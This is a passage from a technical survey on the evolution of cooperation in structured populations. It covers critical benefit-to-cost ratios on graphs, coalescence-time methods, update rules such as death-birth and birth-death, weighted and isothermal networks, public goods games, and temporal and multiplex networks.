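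McAvoy and Allen also warn against ranking graphs by their critical ratios alone. They give two graphs of 50 nodes where, at b = 10 and c = 1, selection increases the fixation probability more on the graph with the higher ratio. In a more extreme pair with 100 nodes each, two joined stars with 49 leaves each have a ratio of 2.54, and a regular graph with k = 3 has a ratio of 3.13. At the same b and c, the fixation probability is about 0.01 + 0.07δ on the stars and 0.01 + 1.08δ on the regular graph, so selection has about fifteen times as large an effect on the regular graph. One type takes over the stars quickly, so selection has little time to act. The critical ratio determines the direction of selection, but the size of its effect also depends on how long the types coexist.

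Later work still uses this expansion. In *Social comparison shapes the evolution of cooperation in structured populations* (2026), the critical ratio for any starting arrangement is again one sum of coalescence quantities divided by another.

### The cost of computing the ratio

As with the equations for mutation, ordinary elimination takes order N⁶ operations, so doubling the population multiplies the work by 64. The problem is much harder without weak selection, where complexity results suggest that no efficient general method exists.

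Allen and colleagues noted that faster matrix multiplication lowers the exponent to 4.75 in theory. In practice they used an approximate solver designed for equations of this kind. On a 2011 laptop, the solver took 12 seconds for 1,000 nodes with an average degree of 4, and 280 seconds for 2,000 nodes with an average degree of 8. The time depended heavily on the network. On a computing cluster, the Facebook network took 25 minutes and the slightly larger co-author network took 23 hours.

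McAvoy's method of 2026 avoids this dependence. Write τ for the table of all coalescence times and P for the table of step probabilities. The equations then take the form

τ − ½Pτ − ½τPᵀ = J + D,

where Pᵀ is P with rows and columns exchanged, J has 1 in every place, and D is zero except on its diagonal. D is needed because the equation for τ(i,j) does not apply when i = j. If D were known, this would be a Sylvester equation, a standard type that one can solve in order N³ operations from the eigenvectors of P. So McAvoy first finds the N unknown entries of D, using the condition that every τ(i,i) is zero. These entries are the remeeting times with a minus sign, which are all that the critical ratio needs.

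Setting up the equations for D is the slow part, taking order N⁴ operations. A more elaborate algorithm would need only slightly more than N³, but McAvoy expects it to be worth using only for very large graphs. On a vertex-transitive graph all the remeeting times are equal, so the equations have a single unknown and the calculation takes only order N³ operations.

On a laptop, the method took 7 seconds for a random graph of 1,000 nodes and 26 minutes for one of 4,000. A standard exact solver took 6 minutes for a graph of 150 nodes, which the new method solves in under a second. The running time doesn't depend on the number of edges. Once the coalescence times for a network of N nodes are known, testing another rule for sharing costs and benefits takes only order N³ operations.

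McAvoy computed critical ratios for eight Facebook networks with 762 to 2,312 members and an average of 39 to 83 friends each. McAvoy also rewired a network of 986 email users at random 100 times, keeping everyone's number of contacts the same. The real network's critical ratio was about 5% higher than that of every rewired version, under each of three rules for sharing costs and benefits. The pattern of connections therefore made cooperation slightly harder than expected from the number of contacts alone. McAvoy presents this single network only as an illustration of what the method can do.

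The equations become sensitive to rounding errors when a random walk takes a long time to spread over the whole graph, as on long cycles or on dense clusters joined by a few edges. Such clusters are among the hardest cases to compute reliably.

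## 2019 to 2026: update rules that defeat cooperation, and the exceptions

The 2017 formula gives the critical ratio of any weighted graph under death-birth updating, but it requires solving for the coalescence times of all pairs of nodes. On isothermal graphs, the weights alone usually give a good estimate. A weighted graph is isothermal if the edge weights add up to the same total at every node, which can be scaled to 1. If weights measure time spent together, everyone on such a graph spends the same total time with others, though one individual may divide it among fifty acquaintances while another spends nearly all of it with a single partner.

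*Evolutionary Games on Isothermal Graphs*, by Allen, Lippner and Nowak, covers the critical benefit-to-cost ratio on these graphs and how it depends on the update rule.

### Effective degree

Suppose the individual on node i picks two neighbours independently, each with probability proportional to edge weight. The chance that it picks the same neighbour twice is the sum of the squares of these probabilities, written 1/κ(i). If node i has k edges of equal weight, κ(i) = k. If one neighbour has half the total weight and five others have a tenth each, node i has six neighbours, but κ(i) is 1/(0.25 + 0.05), or about 3.3. Durrett's effective number of neighbours on infinite lattices is the same quantity.

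Because weights are equal in both directions, 1/κ(i) is also the return probability p(i) of the 2017 formula. On an isothermal graph every node has reproductive value 1/N, so the identity for remeeting times says that the τ(i) add up to N². The two quantities in the 2017 formula then become

t(2) = N − 2 and t(3) − t(1) = N/κ − 2,

where 1/κ is the average of the 1/κ(i), with each node weighted by its remeeting time τ(i). The critical ratio is

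(b/c)* = (N−2)/(N/κ − 2), provided N > 2κ.

This is Chen's ratio with κ in place of k. Allen, Lippner and Nowak call κ the graph's effective degree. For large N, cooperation requires b/c > κ.

The Petersen graph with strong partnerships is an easy case because all its nodes have the same κ(i) and the remeeting times drop out. Each node has an edge of weight 10 to its partner and edges of weight 1 to its other two neighbours, so κ is 144/102, or 1.41. The critical ratio is 8/(10/1.41 − 2), or 1.57, the same value the linear equations gave.

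If the κ(i) differ, calculating κ exactly still requires the remeeting times. But κ is a kind of harmonic mean (the reciprocal of an average of reciprocals), which depends mostly on the smallest values, so a few individuals with hundreds of contacts hardly affect it. Allen, Lippner and Nowak tested estimates of κ that don't use remeeting times on random graphs. In one set of graphs, 200 individuals at random places in a square paired up repeatedly, preferring partners nearby, and the weight of an edge was the share of rounds that its two ends spent together. In another set, networks grew to 400 nodes as newcomers joined, preferring well-connected contacts, and the weights were as even as isothermality allowed. In almost all cases the plain harmonic mean of the κ(i) was the best estimate, and the average number of neighbours was far too high. In one example with 30 nodes, individuals had 5.6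 neighbours on average, but κ was 2.47.

The estimate is best when random walks spread quickly over the graph. The spectral gap g, which is 1 minus the second-largest eigenvalue of the weight matrix, measures how quickly they spread. In a large graph no remeeting time exceeds about N/g, so κ lies between g times the harmonic mean of the κ(i) and 1/g times their arithmetic mean.

Not every network can have isothermal weights. On a star, each leaf's only edge would need weight 1, so the hub's weights would add up to the number of leaves instead of 1.

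### A ring beside a crowd

Suppose a ring and a complete graph have N/2 individuals each, and edges of very small weight join every member of one to every member of the other. Then κ(i) is 2 on the ring and N/2 − 1 in the complete graph. Because the two islands are the same size, the remeeting times have no effect, and κ is the unweighted harmonic mean of the κ(i), 4(N−2)/(N+2).

| N | Average of the κ(i) | Effective degree κ | Critical ratio |
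|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5.5 | 3.27 | 4.38 |
| 100 | 25.5 | 3.84 | 4.08 |
| 1,000 | 250.5 | 3.98 | 4.01 |

The average grows without limit while the critical ratio falls towards 4. The benefit term in the formula depends on the average of 1/κ(i). Because 1/κ(i) is 1/2 on the ring and almost zero in the crowd, the benefit term is half as large as on a ring alone. The cost term is the same as on a ring of N nodes, so the threshold is twice the ring's value of 2.

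One can go further by making the ring much larger than the crowd and alternating the ring's weights between nearly 1 and nearly 0, so that it consists almost entirely of close pairs. κ then approaches 1, so in the limit any b above c suffices, even though the crowd is still large enough that the average of the κ(i) grows without bound. In the unweighted random graphs that Allen and colleagues sampled in 2017, every positive critical ratio was above the average degree, but this pattern need not hold when the weights are uneven.

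### Which step selection acts on

Death-birth and birth-death updating, as defined so far, let fitness affect births only. Fitness can instead affect deaths, which gives four rules.

| Rule | First step | Second step | On a large isothermal graph, cooperation needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death-birth, selection on birth | A random individual dies | Its neighbours compete for the place in proportion to fitness | b/c > κ |
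| Birth-death, selection on death | A random individual reproduces | One neighbour makes way, and less fit neighbours are more likely to | b/c > κ |
| Birth-death, selection on birth | An individual from the whole population reproduces, in proportion to fitness | Its offspring replaces a random neighbour | No ratio is high enough |
| Death-birth, selection on death | An individual from the whole population dies, and less fit ones are more likely to | A random neighbour fills the place | No ratio is high enough |

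In the table, a random neighbour is one picked in proportion to edge weight. Whether birth or death comes first, cooperation fails if selection acts in the first step but can succeed if it acts in the second, where the contestants are neighbours of the same node and hence two edges apart.

Under birth-death updating with selection on birth, helping a neighbour makes the neighbour's offspring more likely to replace the helper. Under death-birth updating with selection on death, helping a neighbour prolongs its life, which leaves fewer vacancies for the helper's offspring. Under both rules, a type spreads only if it earns more than its immediate neighbours. Under birth-death updating with selection on death and death-birth updating with selection on birth, it must instead earn more than individuals two steps away.

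Let m be the number of steps between competitors. Selection favours cooperation if

b[t(m+1) − t(1)] − c·t(m) > 0.

A random walk cannot be back at its start after one step, so by the 2017 rule for lengthening a walk t(2) − t(1) is exactly −1. For m = 1 the condition is therefore

b[t(2) − t(1)] − c·t(1) = −b − (N−1)c > 0.

Taylor, Day and Wild had found this result for symmetric graphs in 2007. For m = 2 the walk can return to its starting vertex, which adds the term N/κ, and b can promote cooperation only through that term.

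The same reasoning applies if benefits travel further than one step, as when microbes release a useful chemical that diffuses away. Only the part of the benefit that lands fewer than m steps from the producer helps production spread, and competition cancels the rest. Suppose a producer on the Petersen graph keeps half of a total benefit B, its three neighbours share the other half, and production costs C. Production then spreads only if B/C exceeds 2.25 when competitors are neighbours, or 1.71 when they are two steps apart.

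On graphs that are not isothermal, the two rules in each half of the table give different conditions, and the cancellation is not exact. Allen, Lippner and Nowak left open whether either of the two unfavourable rules could promote cooperation on any weighted graph.

### Birth-death updating can favour cooperation after all

Chowdhury (2026), in *Protected domains and cooperative invasion on weighted networks*, showed that birth-death updating with selection on birth can favour cooperation. On any network with at least six nodes and a path through all of them, for every b/c above 1, one can choose positive edge weights so that weak selection favours cooperation. This includes all cycles and complete graphs with at least six nodes. It also includes the Petersen graph, where one such path is 45, 12, 34, 15, 23, 14, 25, 13, 24, 35. With equal weights, the Petersen graph's critical ratio under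 this rule is −9.

The simplest case is a path of six nodes, numbered 1 to 6, whose five edges have the weights 1,000,000, 100, 1, 100 and 1,000,000. The probability that an offspring lands on a given neighbour is the weight of the edge to that neighbour divided by the total weight of the parent's edges. Node 3 therefore sends 100 of every 101 offspring to node 2 and one to node 4. Node 2 has a much heavier edge to node 1, so it sends only one offspring in 10,001 back to node 3 and the rest to node 1. Node 1 sends all of its offspring to node 2.

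The weights are the same in both directions, but influence runs almost entirely one way. Node 3 repeatedly spreads its type to node 2, which passes it on to node 1, and types rarely spread back. Chowdhury calls node 3 a pin and nodes 1 and 2 its followers. In the other half, node 4 is the pin and nodes 5 and 6 are its followers.

Suppose a cooperator appears among defectors.

- If it appears on a follower, the defector on the pin soon replaces its line, whatever the payoffs.
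- If it appears on a pin, which happens one third of the time, the two followers soon become cooperators as well. Three cooperators then face three defectors.
- The cooperators now earn close to b − c each and the defectors close to nothing. The standoff ends when an offspring of one pin lands on the other, because the followers of the conquered pin then change type too. Each pin manages this in proportion to its fitness, so the cooperators win with probability [1 + δ(b−c)]/[2 + δ(b−c)], which exceeds one half if b > c.

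Hence

ρC ≈ 1/6 + δ(b−c)/12.

Each pin and its followers compete as a unit, although selection still acts on one individual at a time. Helping does not backfire here because the cooperator on the pin gives nearly all of its help to a follower whose offspring go elsewhere.

The construction also explains why six nodes are needed. A follower must be able to send its offspring somewhere other than back to the pin, so each pin needs at least two followers. On longer paths, the extra nodes become followers too. If the network has edges outside the path, those edges get weights small enough not to affect the contest.

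### Why b must exceed c

If b ≤ c, no set of weights allows cooperation to succeed. On any edge between a cooperator and a defector, each player has at least one neighbor of the other type, so the benefits the cooperator receives exceed the defector's by less than b. When b ≤ c, this difference is less than the cost, and the cooperator earns less than the defector. The population changes only across such edges. Under neutral drift, changes in the two directions balance when weighted by reproductive value, so selection lowers the cooperators' total reproductive value on average at every step. The argument holds for any strength of selection that leaves all fitnesses positive. Chowdhury's bound is strict, since any positive weights that allow cooperation to succeed have a critical ratio above 1, which approaches 1 only as the weights become increasingly unequal. On many networks, such as those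 with isothermal weights, no benefit is large enough for cooperation to succeed under this rule.

### How unequal the weights must be

The critical ratio for the six-node path is about 1 + 6/q for large q when the middle edge has weight 1, the edges next to it have weight q, and the outer edges have weight q³. The table gives exact values for this path and for smaller networks. The last two columns differ in where the first cooperator appears.

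| Network | Edge weights, in order | Lowest ratio any weights can approach | Critical ratio, random node | Critical ratio, newborn mutants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path of six | 1,000, 10, 1, 10, 1,000 | 1 | 2.32 | 11.5 |
| Path of six | 1,000,000, 100, 1, 100, 1,000,000 | 1 | 1.06 | 1.25 |
| Cycle of five | 1, 64, 8.4 million, 8.4 million, 64 | 1.5 | 1.60 | 1.61 |
| Cycle of four | 1, 40, 64,000, 40 | 3 | 3.68 | 6.28 |
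| Path of five | 6,400, 1, 80, 41 million | 7 | 7.80 | none |

A ratio of a thousand between the heaviest and lightest contacts lowers the threshold to 2.3, and a ratio of about a million brings it close to 1. The waiting times are still modest. On the six-node path, a successful takeover lasts about 3q steps on average, because the contest between the two halves ends when an offspring crosses the middle edge.

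On a cycle of four, two pins are adjacent, and the other two nodes connect them on the far side. When one pin cooperates and the other defects, the types of these two nodes keep changing, and the boundary between cooperators and defectors is equally likely to be in any of three positions. The neighbour that the cooperating pin mostly plays with is a cooperator two thirds of the time, and the corresponding neighbour of the defecting pin is a cooperator one third of the time. The cooperating pin's payoff is therefore higher by b/3 − c, and the threshold is 3. With three nodes between the pins, as on the cycle of five, the difference is 2b/3 − c and the threshold is 1.5.

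The five-node path can hold one pin with two followers, but the remaining two nodes form a pair whose members constantly replace each other. A cooperator that appears in this pair must first replace its defecting partner, which earns b while the cooperator earns −c. To leading order, and up to a common factor, a start on the pin contributes b − 3c and a start on either node of the pair contributes −2c, so the total is proportional to b − 7c. Chowdhury proved that no weights on this path give a critical ratio below 7. Paths of four or fewer nodes never favour cooperation under this rule.

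Tight groups alone are not enough for birth-death updating to favour cooperation. If five individuals form a pair and a trio, with one weight inside each group and one weight between groups, no choice of weights makes birth-death updating favour cooperation, because any newcomer must first establish itself inside a group. Under death-birth updating, tight pairs were the best structure. On the cycle of four, the weights that give a low critical ratio are nearly opposite under the two rules. With weights 1, 0.01, 1 and 0.01, which make two close pairs, the critical ratio is 1.04 under death-birth updating, and birth-death updating never favours cooperation because the graph is isothermal. With weights 1, 40, 64,000 and 40, the ratio is about 1,770 under death-birth updating and 3.68 under birth-death updating.

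### Where mutants arise

So far the first cooperator has appeared on a random node, as it might if it came from outside. If mutations instead happen at birth, a mutant appears on the node the newborn fills. On the six-node path with q = 100, offspring land on a pin about a hundredth as often as on an average node, so only about one new mutant in 300 starts on a pin.

This lowers the fixation probability of any new mutant, even without selection, because most mutants start as followers and soon disappear. In the limit of very unequal weights, selection is as strong as before relative to that lower baseline, and it multiplies a cooperator's chance of fixation by 1 + δ(b−c)/2 in both cases. The change also raises the critical ratio. Mutants on followers now outnumber those on pins so heavily that their small disadvantage counts for more, and suppressing it takes a larger gap between the weights.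 With weights of 1,000 and 10, the critical ratio rises from 2.3 to 11.5.

Cooperation cannot succeed on the path of five with newborn mutants, because they land mostly in the unprotected pair. Among networks of up to five nodes, cooperation can succeed with newborn mutants only if the network contains a cycle of four or five nodes. With randomly placed mutants, it can succeed on any five-node network that has a path through all its nodes.

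Chowdhury determined the lowest approachable ratio for 17 of the 21 connected networks with five nodes. For the other four, which are dense, the value lies between 1 and 1.5, and Chowdhury conjectures that it is 1.5.

The result also depends on averaging payoffs and on giving everyone the same chance to reproduce under neutral drift, however heavy their edges. If payoffs accumulate instead, a larger b harms cooperation for randomly placed mutants at every set of weights in the table. The same happens if individuals reproduce in proportion to the weight of their contacts, because the pins lose their advantage in reproductive value. Chowdhury did not rule out that other weights would work under these conventions.

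### Mixing the two rules

Real populations do not keep to one order of birth and death. Zukewich, Kurella and colleagues (2013), in *Consolidating Birth-Death and Death-Birth Processes in Structured Populations*, let each step follow death-birth updating with probability θ and birth-death updating otherwise, with selection on birth in both. Pair approximation gives a cooperator a lead of b/k − c over its rival in a death-birth contest and of −c in a birth-death contest. The average lead is θb/k − c, so on a large regular graph cooperation needs

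b/c > k/θ.

When half the steps are of each kind, the threshold doubles. Zukewich and colleagues conclude that results from pure birth-death updating are not robust, because it is a special case in which the effects of helping relatives and competing with them cancel. Their simulations on a square lattice of 100 nodes agreed well with the prediction.

In a small population, however, a little death-birth updating is not enough. The exact conditions for the two rules combine in the same proportions, which gives

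(b/c)* = k(N−1−θ)/[θN − k(1+θ)], provided θ > k/(N−k).

At θ = 1/2, the critical ratio for the lattice of 100 nodes is 8.95, compared with 8 from pair approximation. On the Petersen graph, selection can favor cooperation only if more than three sevenths of the steps are death-birth, and the critical ratio at θ = 1/2 is 51. On an isothermal graph, κ can replace k.

On graphs with unequal degrees, mixing birth-death and death-birth updating also changes the neutral process. Brewster, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Mixed updating in structured populations*, proved that at θ = 1/2 a neutral mutant takes over with probability 1/N from any node of any unweighted graph. At this value, the advantage that death-birth updating gives mutants starting at well-connected nodes exactly offsets the advantage that birth-death updating gives those starting at poorly connected nodes. On the line of three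 nodes, a mutant in the middle takes over with probability 1/3, compared with 1/2 under pure death-birth updating and 1/5 under pure birth-death updating. They studied types with fixed fitness and did not extend the game's threshold to such graphs.

### When individuals hold on to their own strategy

Death-birth updating ignores the strategy of the individual whose place is open. That suits an actual death, but someone who reconsiders a habit may give their present one some weight. Wang and Szolnoki (2023), in *Evolution of cooperation under a generalized death-birth process*, gave the focal individual's own fitness a weight v, and its neighbours' fitness a weight 1 − v, in the contest for its next strategy. On graphs where every node is equivalent, the critical ratio is

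(b/c)* = k(N − 2 + Nv)/(N − 2k − Nv).

The critical benefit-to-cost ratio approaches k(1+v)/(1−v) for large N. In a finite population, it becomes infinite at v = 1 − 2k/N, and beyond that point no benefit is large enough for selection to favor cooperation. On the Petersen graph, the ratio is 6 at v = 0, 9 at v = 0.1 and 33 at v = 0.3, and it becomes infinite at v = 0.4.

The formula is the mixed-updating formula with θ = (1−v)/(1+v). Imitation updating belongs to the same family, with the focal individual as one of k + 1 equal candidates, so v = 1/(k+1) and θ = k/(k+2). On the Petersen graph, v = 0.25 and both formulas give a critical benefit-to-cost ratio of 21, in agreement with Chen's theorem for imitation.

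A reluctance to change strategy favours defectors even when it is the same for everyone, because it makes the focal individual compete with its own neighbours. A cooperator has helped all of these competitors, while a defector has helped none.

Wang and Szolnoki tested the tipping point on square lattices, starting with about half the population cooperating. With 36 individuals, the tipping point is at a weight of v = 0.78. At v = 0.4 and v = 0.6, the final share of cooperators rose above one half near the predicted benefit-to-cost ratios of 14.2 and 34.8, but at v = 0.8 it fell as the benefit grew. With 400 individuals, the tipping point is at v = 0.98, and larger benefits helped cooperators at all the weights they tried. They note that inertia makes cooperation harder here, but has generally helped it in simulations with stronger selection. They argue that cooperators spread slowly anyway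 in those simulations, because they first have to build a cluster, so inertia slows defectors more.

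## 2018 to 2026: other payoffs, group games and changing networks

Coalescence times come from neutral drift, so a new payoff function can reuse existing times, but a new rule for who replaces whom requires new ones. Wang and colleagues use this distinction to sort current research by difficulty. Games whose payoffs contain products of strategies are of intermediate difficulty because they can require the meeting times of three or more random walks.

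### One formula for many payoffs

Suppose a cooperator on node j pays c·γ(j) in total and gives b·β(j,ℓ) to the individual on node ℓ. For death-birth updating, McAvoy, Allen and Nowak (2019), in *Social goods dilemmas in heterogeneous societies*, give the exact critical ratio:

(b/c)* = Σ π(i)p₂(i,j)γ(j)τ(i,j) ÷ Σ π(i)p₂(i,j)β(ℓ,j)[τ(i,ℓ) − τ(j,ℓ)].

Here p₂(i,j) is the probability that a two-step random walk from i ends at j, and the sums run over all nodes. The denominator describes help from ℓ to j, which promotes cooperation if j is more closely related to ℓ than j's rival i is.

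Averaged payoffs give the 2017 formula, t(2)/[t(3) − t(1)]. With accumulated payoffs, a cooperator pays c for each of its w(j) neighbours and each neighbour gets b, so the ratio is

(b/c)* = Σ π(i)p₂(i,j)w(j)τ(i,j) ÷ Σ π(i)p₂(i,j)w(ℓ,j)[τ(i,ℓ) − τ(j,ℓ)].

If individuals play on one graph and replace each other on another, let e(j,ℓ) be the share of j's games that it plays with ℓ. With averaged payoffs, the ratio is

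(b/c)* = t(2) ÷ Σ π(i)p₂(i,j)e(j,ℓ)[τ(i,ℓ) − τ(j,ℓ)],

where everything except e comes from the replacement graph. For example, suppose replacement follows the Petersen graph, but each individual plays only a share q of its games with its three neighbours and the rest with the six others. The ratio is then 8/(10q/3 − 2). It is 6 at q = 1, 12 at q = 0.8 and infinite at q = 0.6.

### The star under different payoff conventions

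McAvoy and colleagues also study pairwise-comparison updating, in which a random individual copies a random neighbour with probability equal to the neighbour's share of their combined fitness. Neutral drift is the same as in the death-birth case, except that half the steps change nothing, so π and τ are the same. Rivals are now one step apart, so p(i,j) replaces p₂(i,j). The rule never favours cooperation on graphs whose nodes are all equivalent.

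On a star with n leaves, the outcome depends on the payoff convention. The coalescence time is (3n−1)/(n+1) for the hub and a leaf, and 4n/(n+1) for two leaves. The formula then gives these critical ratios.

| What a cooperator pays and gives | Critical ratio | 10 leaves | Limit for many leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged payoffs | −(3n−1)/(n+1) | −2.64 | −3 |
| Accumulated payoffs | (3n−1)(n+1)/(n²−6n+1) | 7.78 | 3 |
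| c in total, and b to each neighbour | 2(3n−1)/(n²−6n+1) | 1.41 | 0 |
| c in total, and b divided among its neighbours | 2n(3n−1)/[(n+1)(n²−4n+1)] | 0.86 | 0 |

On the star, weak selection can favour cooperation with accumulated payoffs once there are six leaves, but with averaged payoffs it can favour only spite. This is because leaves copy a successful hub, and a cooperating hub with n leaves can receive up to n(b − c) under accumulation but at most b − c under averaging. Under death-birth updating, the critical ratio is infinite for all four conventions, because the hub never competes with a leaf for a vacant place.

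The last two rows describe different kinds of goods. Maintaining a public park costs the same however many people use it, and each user gets the full benefit. Donating a fixed amount of blood also has a fixed cost, but the recipients have to share the blood. McAvoy and colleagues show that giving the whole donation to one randomly chosen neighbour leads to the same critical ratio as dividing it.

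Selection can favour contributing to such a shared good even when it costs more than the benefit it produces. On a star with ten leaves, let b = 0.9 and c = 1. If everyone contributes, the hub earns 8 and each leaf loses 0.91, so the population loses 1.1 in total. Weak selection still favours contributing, because b/c is above the critical ratio of 0.86. A contributor that starts on a leaf must first reach the hub and spread to a few leaves by drift. Once the number of contributing leaves exceeds c/b + 1/n, where n is the number of leaves, the hub earns more than anyone else and its type tends to spread. A defector that appears among contributors has to compete with a high-earning hub from the start.

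With accumulated payoffs, McAvoy and colleagues prove that a positive critical ratio is never below 1, so cooperation that selection favours always adds to total wealth. This need not hold for goods with fixed costs. On a co-authorship network of 379 scientists under imitation updating, the critical ratio is 7.21 for accumulated payoffs, 2.57 for a good shared among neighbours and 0.85 for a good that every neighbour enjoys in full. For the shared good at b/c = 2.57, 75 of the 379 scientists are worse off when everyone contributes than when nobody does. Everyone is better off only if b/c is at least 34.

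Redistribution can reduce this harm. If each contributor puts a share θ of its benefit into a pool for the whole population, the critical ratio rises by a factor of 1/(1−θ). On a star of 100 individuals with b = 2 and c = 1, the leaves gain from universal contribution once θ reaches about one half. This doubles the critical ratio, but only from about 0.06 to 0.12. Joshua Plotkin, an evolutionary biologist whose group reached a related conclusion in *Nature*, told Penn Today that "equality and cooperation are often in conflict".

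### Payoffs that depend on products of strategies

In all these games, a cooperator's contribution does not depend on what its partner does. Tit-for-tat against "always defect" is different, because after the first round help flows only between two tit-for-tat players. Let λ be the probability that a pair plays another round. The structure coefficient σ is enough to compare the two fixation probabilities. In the donation game with averaged payoffs, weak selection favours tit-for-tat over defection if

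b/c > [(2−λ)R + λ]/[(2−λ) + λR],

where R is the critical ratio for unconditional cooperation. At λ = 1/2, the threshold on the Petersen graph under death-birth updating falls from 6 to 2.11. On a star, where R is infinite, it becomes (2−λ)/λ, or 3 at λ = 1/2.

Comparing ρC with 1/N requires more information. *Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) derives the exact condition for any two-player game on any unweighted graph under death-birth updating. The condition includes the expected time for three random walks to meet, multiplied by the game's synergy. This product is zero for the donation game, which has no synergy.

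They apply the condition to populations whose game changes at random between the donation game and a snowdrift game. In the snowdrift game, a single cooperator gives both players the full benefit b, and two cooperators share the cost. On a complete graph of N individuals, cooperation can succeed if the share of donation games is below (2N−4)/(2N−1), which is 16/19 for ten individuals. If the two games are equally common there, the critical ratio is 3.85, compared with −9 for the donation game alone. A lone cooperator benefits in the snowdrift game, so cooperation can succeed here without clustering.

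### Public goods games on any graph

In a public goods game, each cooperator contributes c to a pool, the pool is multiplied by a factor r, and all members of the group share it equally. On a graph, each individual usually hosts one game for itself and its neighbours, and also joins the games its neighbours host. Payoffs are still sums of individual contributions, so pairwise coalescence times are enough to find the critical value of r. *Spatial public goods games on any population structure* (Wang and Su, 2024, later published in *Science Advances*) used them to find the exact value for every unweighted graph.

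On the star under death-birth updating, only the competition among leaves matters, as before. Each leaf plays in its own two-person game and in the hub's game. All leaves receive the same share of the hub's pool, and any contribution the hub makes to their own games is the same for each. A cooperating leaf's payoff therefore differs from a defecting leaf's only by the rc/2 it recovers from its own game and the 2c it pays. Cooperation succeeds if r > 4, for any number of leaves, whereas no benefit is large enough in the donation game.

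This result is less favourable to cooperation than it looks, because when r exceeds 4 a leaf gets back more than it contributes, whatever the others do. The star therefore favours cooperation only where leaves no longer face a social dilemma. The same caution applies to other small networks. Wang and Su found a critical r between 0 and 30 on 99.12% of the small networks they examined under death-birth updating. But a member of a group of G people gets back r/G for each unit it contributes, so it gains from contributing when r is above the size of every group it joins.

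On a regular graph where every pair of nodes is interchangeable, the values from the 2007 calculation give the threshold directly. Under death-birth updating, a benefit to the cooperator itself counts N − 2, a benefit to a neighbour N/k − 2, and a benefit to anyone else −2. On the Petersen graph, a contributor receives 1/4 of what its contributions produce, its neighbours receive 3/8 in total, and the other six also receive 3/8. The value of contributing is then

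r × [(1/4)(8) + (3/8)(4/3) − (3/8)(2)] = 1.75r,

and the cost is 8, so r must exceed 4.57. In groups of four, contributing pays for itself at r = 4, so between 4 and 4.57 selection opposes a behaviour that benefits the contributor. In such a small population, the gains to its competitors outweigh its own.

For all such graphs, with G = k + 1, the critical value is

r* = (N−2)G² / {N[G + 2 + (G−2)C] − 2G²},

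provided the denominator is positive. C is the clustering coefficient, the share of pairs of an individual's neighbours who are also neighbours of each other. Two neighbours always meet in the two games that they host, and a common neighbour gives them a third. Triangles therefore direct more of the benefit to neighbours and less to others. Under death-birth updating a benefit to a neighbour is worth more, so triangles lower the threshold. Under pairwise comparison, all benefits to others count −1, triangles have no effect, and the threshold is (N−1)G/(N−G).

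| Graph | Critical r, death-birth | Critical r, pairwise comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Cycle of 10 | 2.25 | 3.86 |
| Petersen graph | 4.57 | 6 |
| Complete graph | infinite | infinite |
| Large square lattice, 4 neighbours | 3.57 | 5 |
| Large square lattice, 8 neighbours | 5.79 | 9 |
| Large star | 4 | 4 |
| Large star with its leaves joined in pairs | 3.38 | 5.25 |
| Many large stars with joined hubs | 1.33 | 2 |

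The large lattice with four neighbours is a clearer success for cooperation than the star, because a contribution to a group of five returns less to the contributor than they put in until r reaches 5. In the star with paired leaves, triangles lower the threshold under death-birth updating and raise it under pairwise comparison. Wang and Su found that in random networks of 100 individuals, more clustering makes cooperation easier under death-birth updating but has little effect under pairwise comparison.

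In *Evolutionary dynamics of pairwise and group cooperation in heterogeneous social networks*, Wang, Yi and colleagues (2025) approximate the thresholds for weighted networks by assuming that neighbours' strategies are uncorrelated under neutral drift, which avoids solving for coalescence times. They propose weighting each edge by 1 divided by the product of the numbers of neighbours at its two ends. This strengthens ties between people with few contacts and weakens those between hubs. In tests on 30,000 random networks and 13 real ones, these weights generally lowered the thresholds for both the donation game and the public goods game.

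### One-way relationships

The Petersen graph contains two separate rings of five nodes. Suppose each individual helps only the next one around its ring, which changes the payoffs, while replacement still follows every edge in both directions. Nobody directly returns the help they receive, but the critical ratio under death-birth updating is still 6, because each cooperator still helps a neighbour.

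The neutral process changes if replacement also runs one way, as when students copy teachers but not the reverse. Wang and colleagues list a 2022 study of asymmetric interactions by Su, Allen and Plotkin among the applications of pair approximation. Tracing lines of descent also solves the case of a very large random network. Suppose each individual has k models and is a model for k others, and no relationship runs both ways. An individual's models help it, and their offspring can replace it.

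Two models of the same individual are almost never related in such a network, so a cooperator's rivals are unrelated to it unless the rival is the cooperator itself. The only relatives that matter are the cooperator and its own models. Let m be the probability that the lines of descent from an individual and one of its models ever meet. Either line is equally likely to move first. If the individual's line moves first, it reaches the model with probability 1/k and otherwise never meets the model's line. If the model's line moves first, the gap grows to two steps, and the individual's line must close both. Hence

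m = 1/(2k) + m²/2, so m = 1 − √(1 − 1/k).

The critical ratio is 1/m, or k + √(k² − k). For k = 3 it is 5.45, compared with 3 if everyone had three two-way neighbours. But each person in the one-way network has six contacts, and with six two-way neighbours the ratio would be 6. One-way relationships therefore make cooperation harder for a given number of models, but slightly easier for a given number of contacts.

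### Several layers at once

People interact in several settings, such as work and family, and success in one can make them more influential in another. Chen, Chen and Fu (2026), in *Evolution of cooperation in multiplex interaction networks*, model two layers of interaction. On each layer, individuals play only with those who share a particular trait. An individual's total payoff is the sum of its payoffs from both layers. Offspring can replace anyone in the population, so there is no fixed graph.

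Under weak selection, each of the two layers has a separate condition for cooperation, with its own σ. If strategies rarely mutate and each trait mutates at a rate of 3/N per birth, the critical ratio on a layer is 7.8 for a trait with two possible values, 2.11 for ten values and 1.4 for very many. The ratio falls because more values divide the population into smaller groups whose members are more likely to be related. If the trait on the first layer restricts the trait on the second to three values, the ratio on the second layer is 4.6, however many values exist in total. In simulations with stronger selection, adding payoffs across layers can change the level of cooperation even if the traits are independent, so the conditions are separate only under weak selection.

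### Networks that change over time

On a fixed network, the population has unlimited time for one type to take over. If the network changes before one type takes over, the speed of the process also matters. *Temporal networks provide a unifying understanding of the evolution of cooperation* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2023; published in *Nature Communications* in 2026) studies this effect under imitation updating with accumulated payoffs. The simulations use populations of 200 on an underlying network with an average of six neighbours, and only a random share of the edges is active in each of 100 successive snapshots.

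If the same edges are always active, scale-free networks have a higher critical benefit-to-cost ratio than random regular networks. When only 30% of the edges are active at a time, random regular networks have the higher ratio, but at 70% scale-free networks do again. The simulations used 400,000 runs for each fixation probability, at a selection strength of 0.01.

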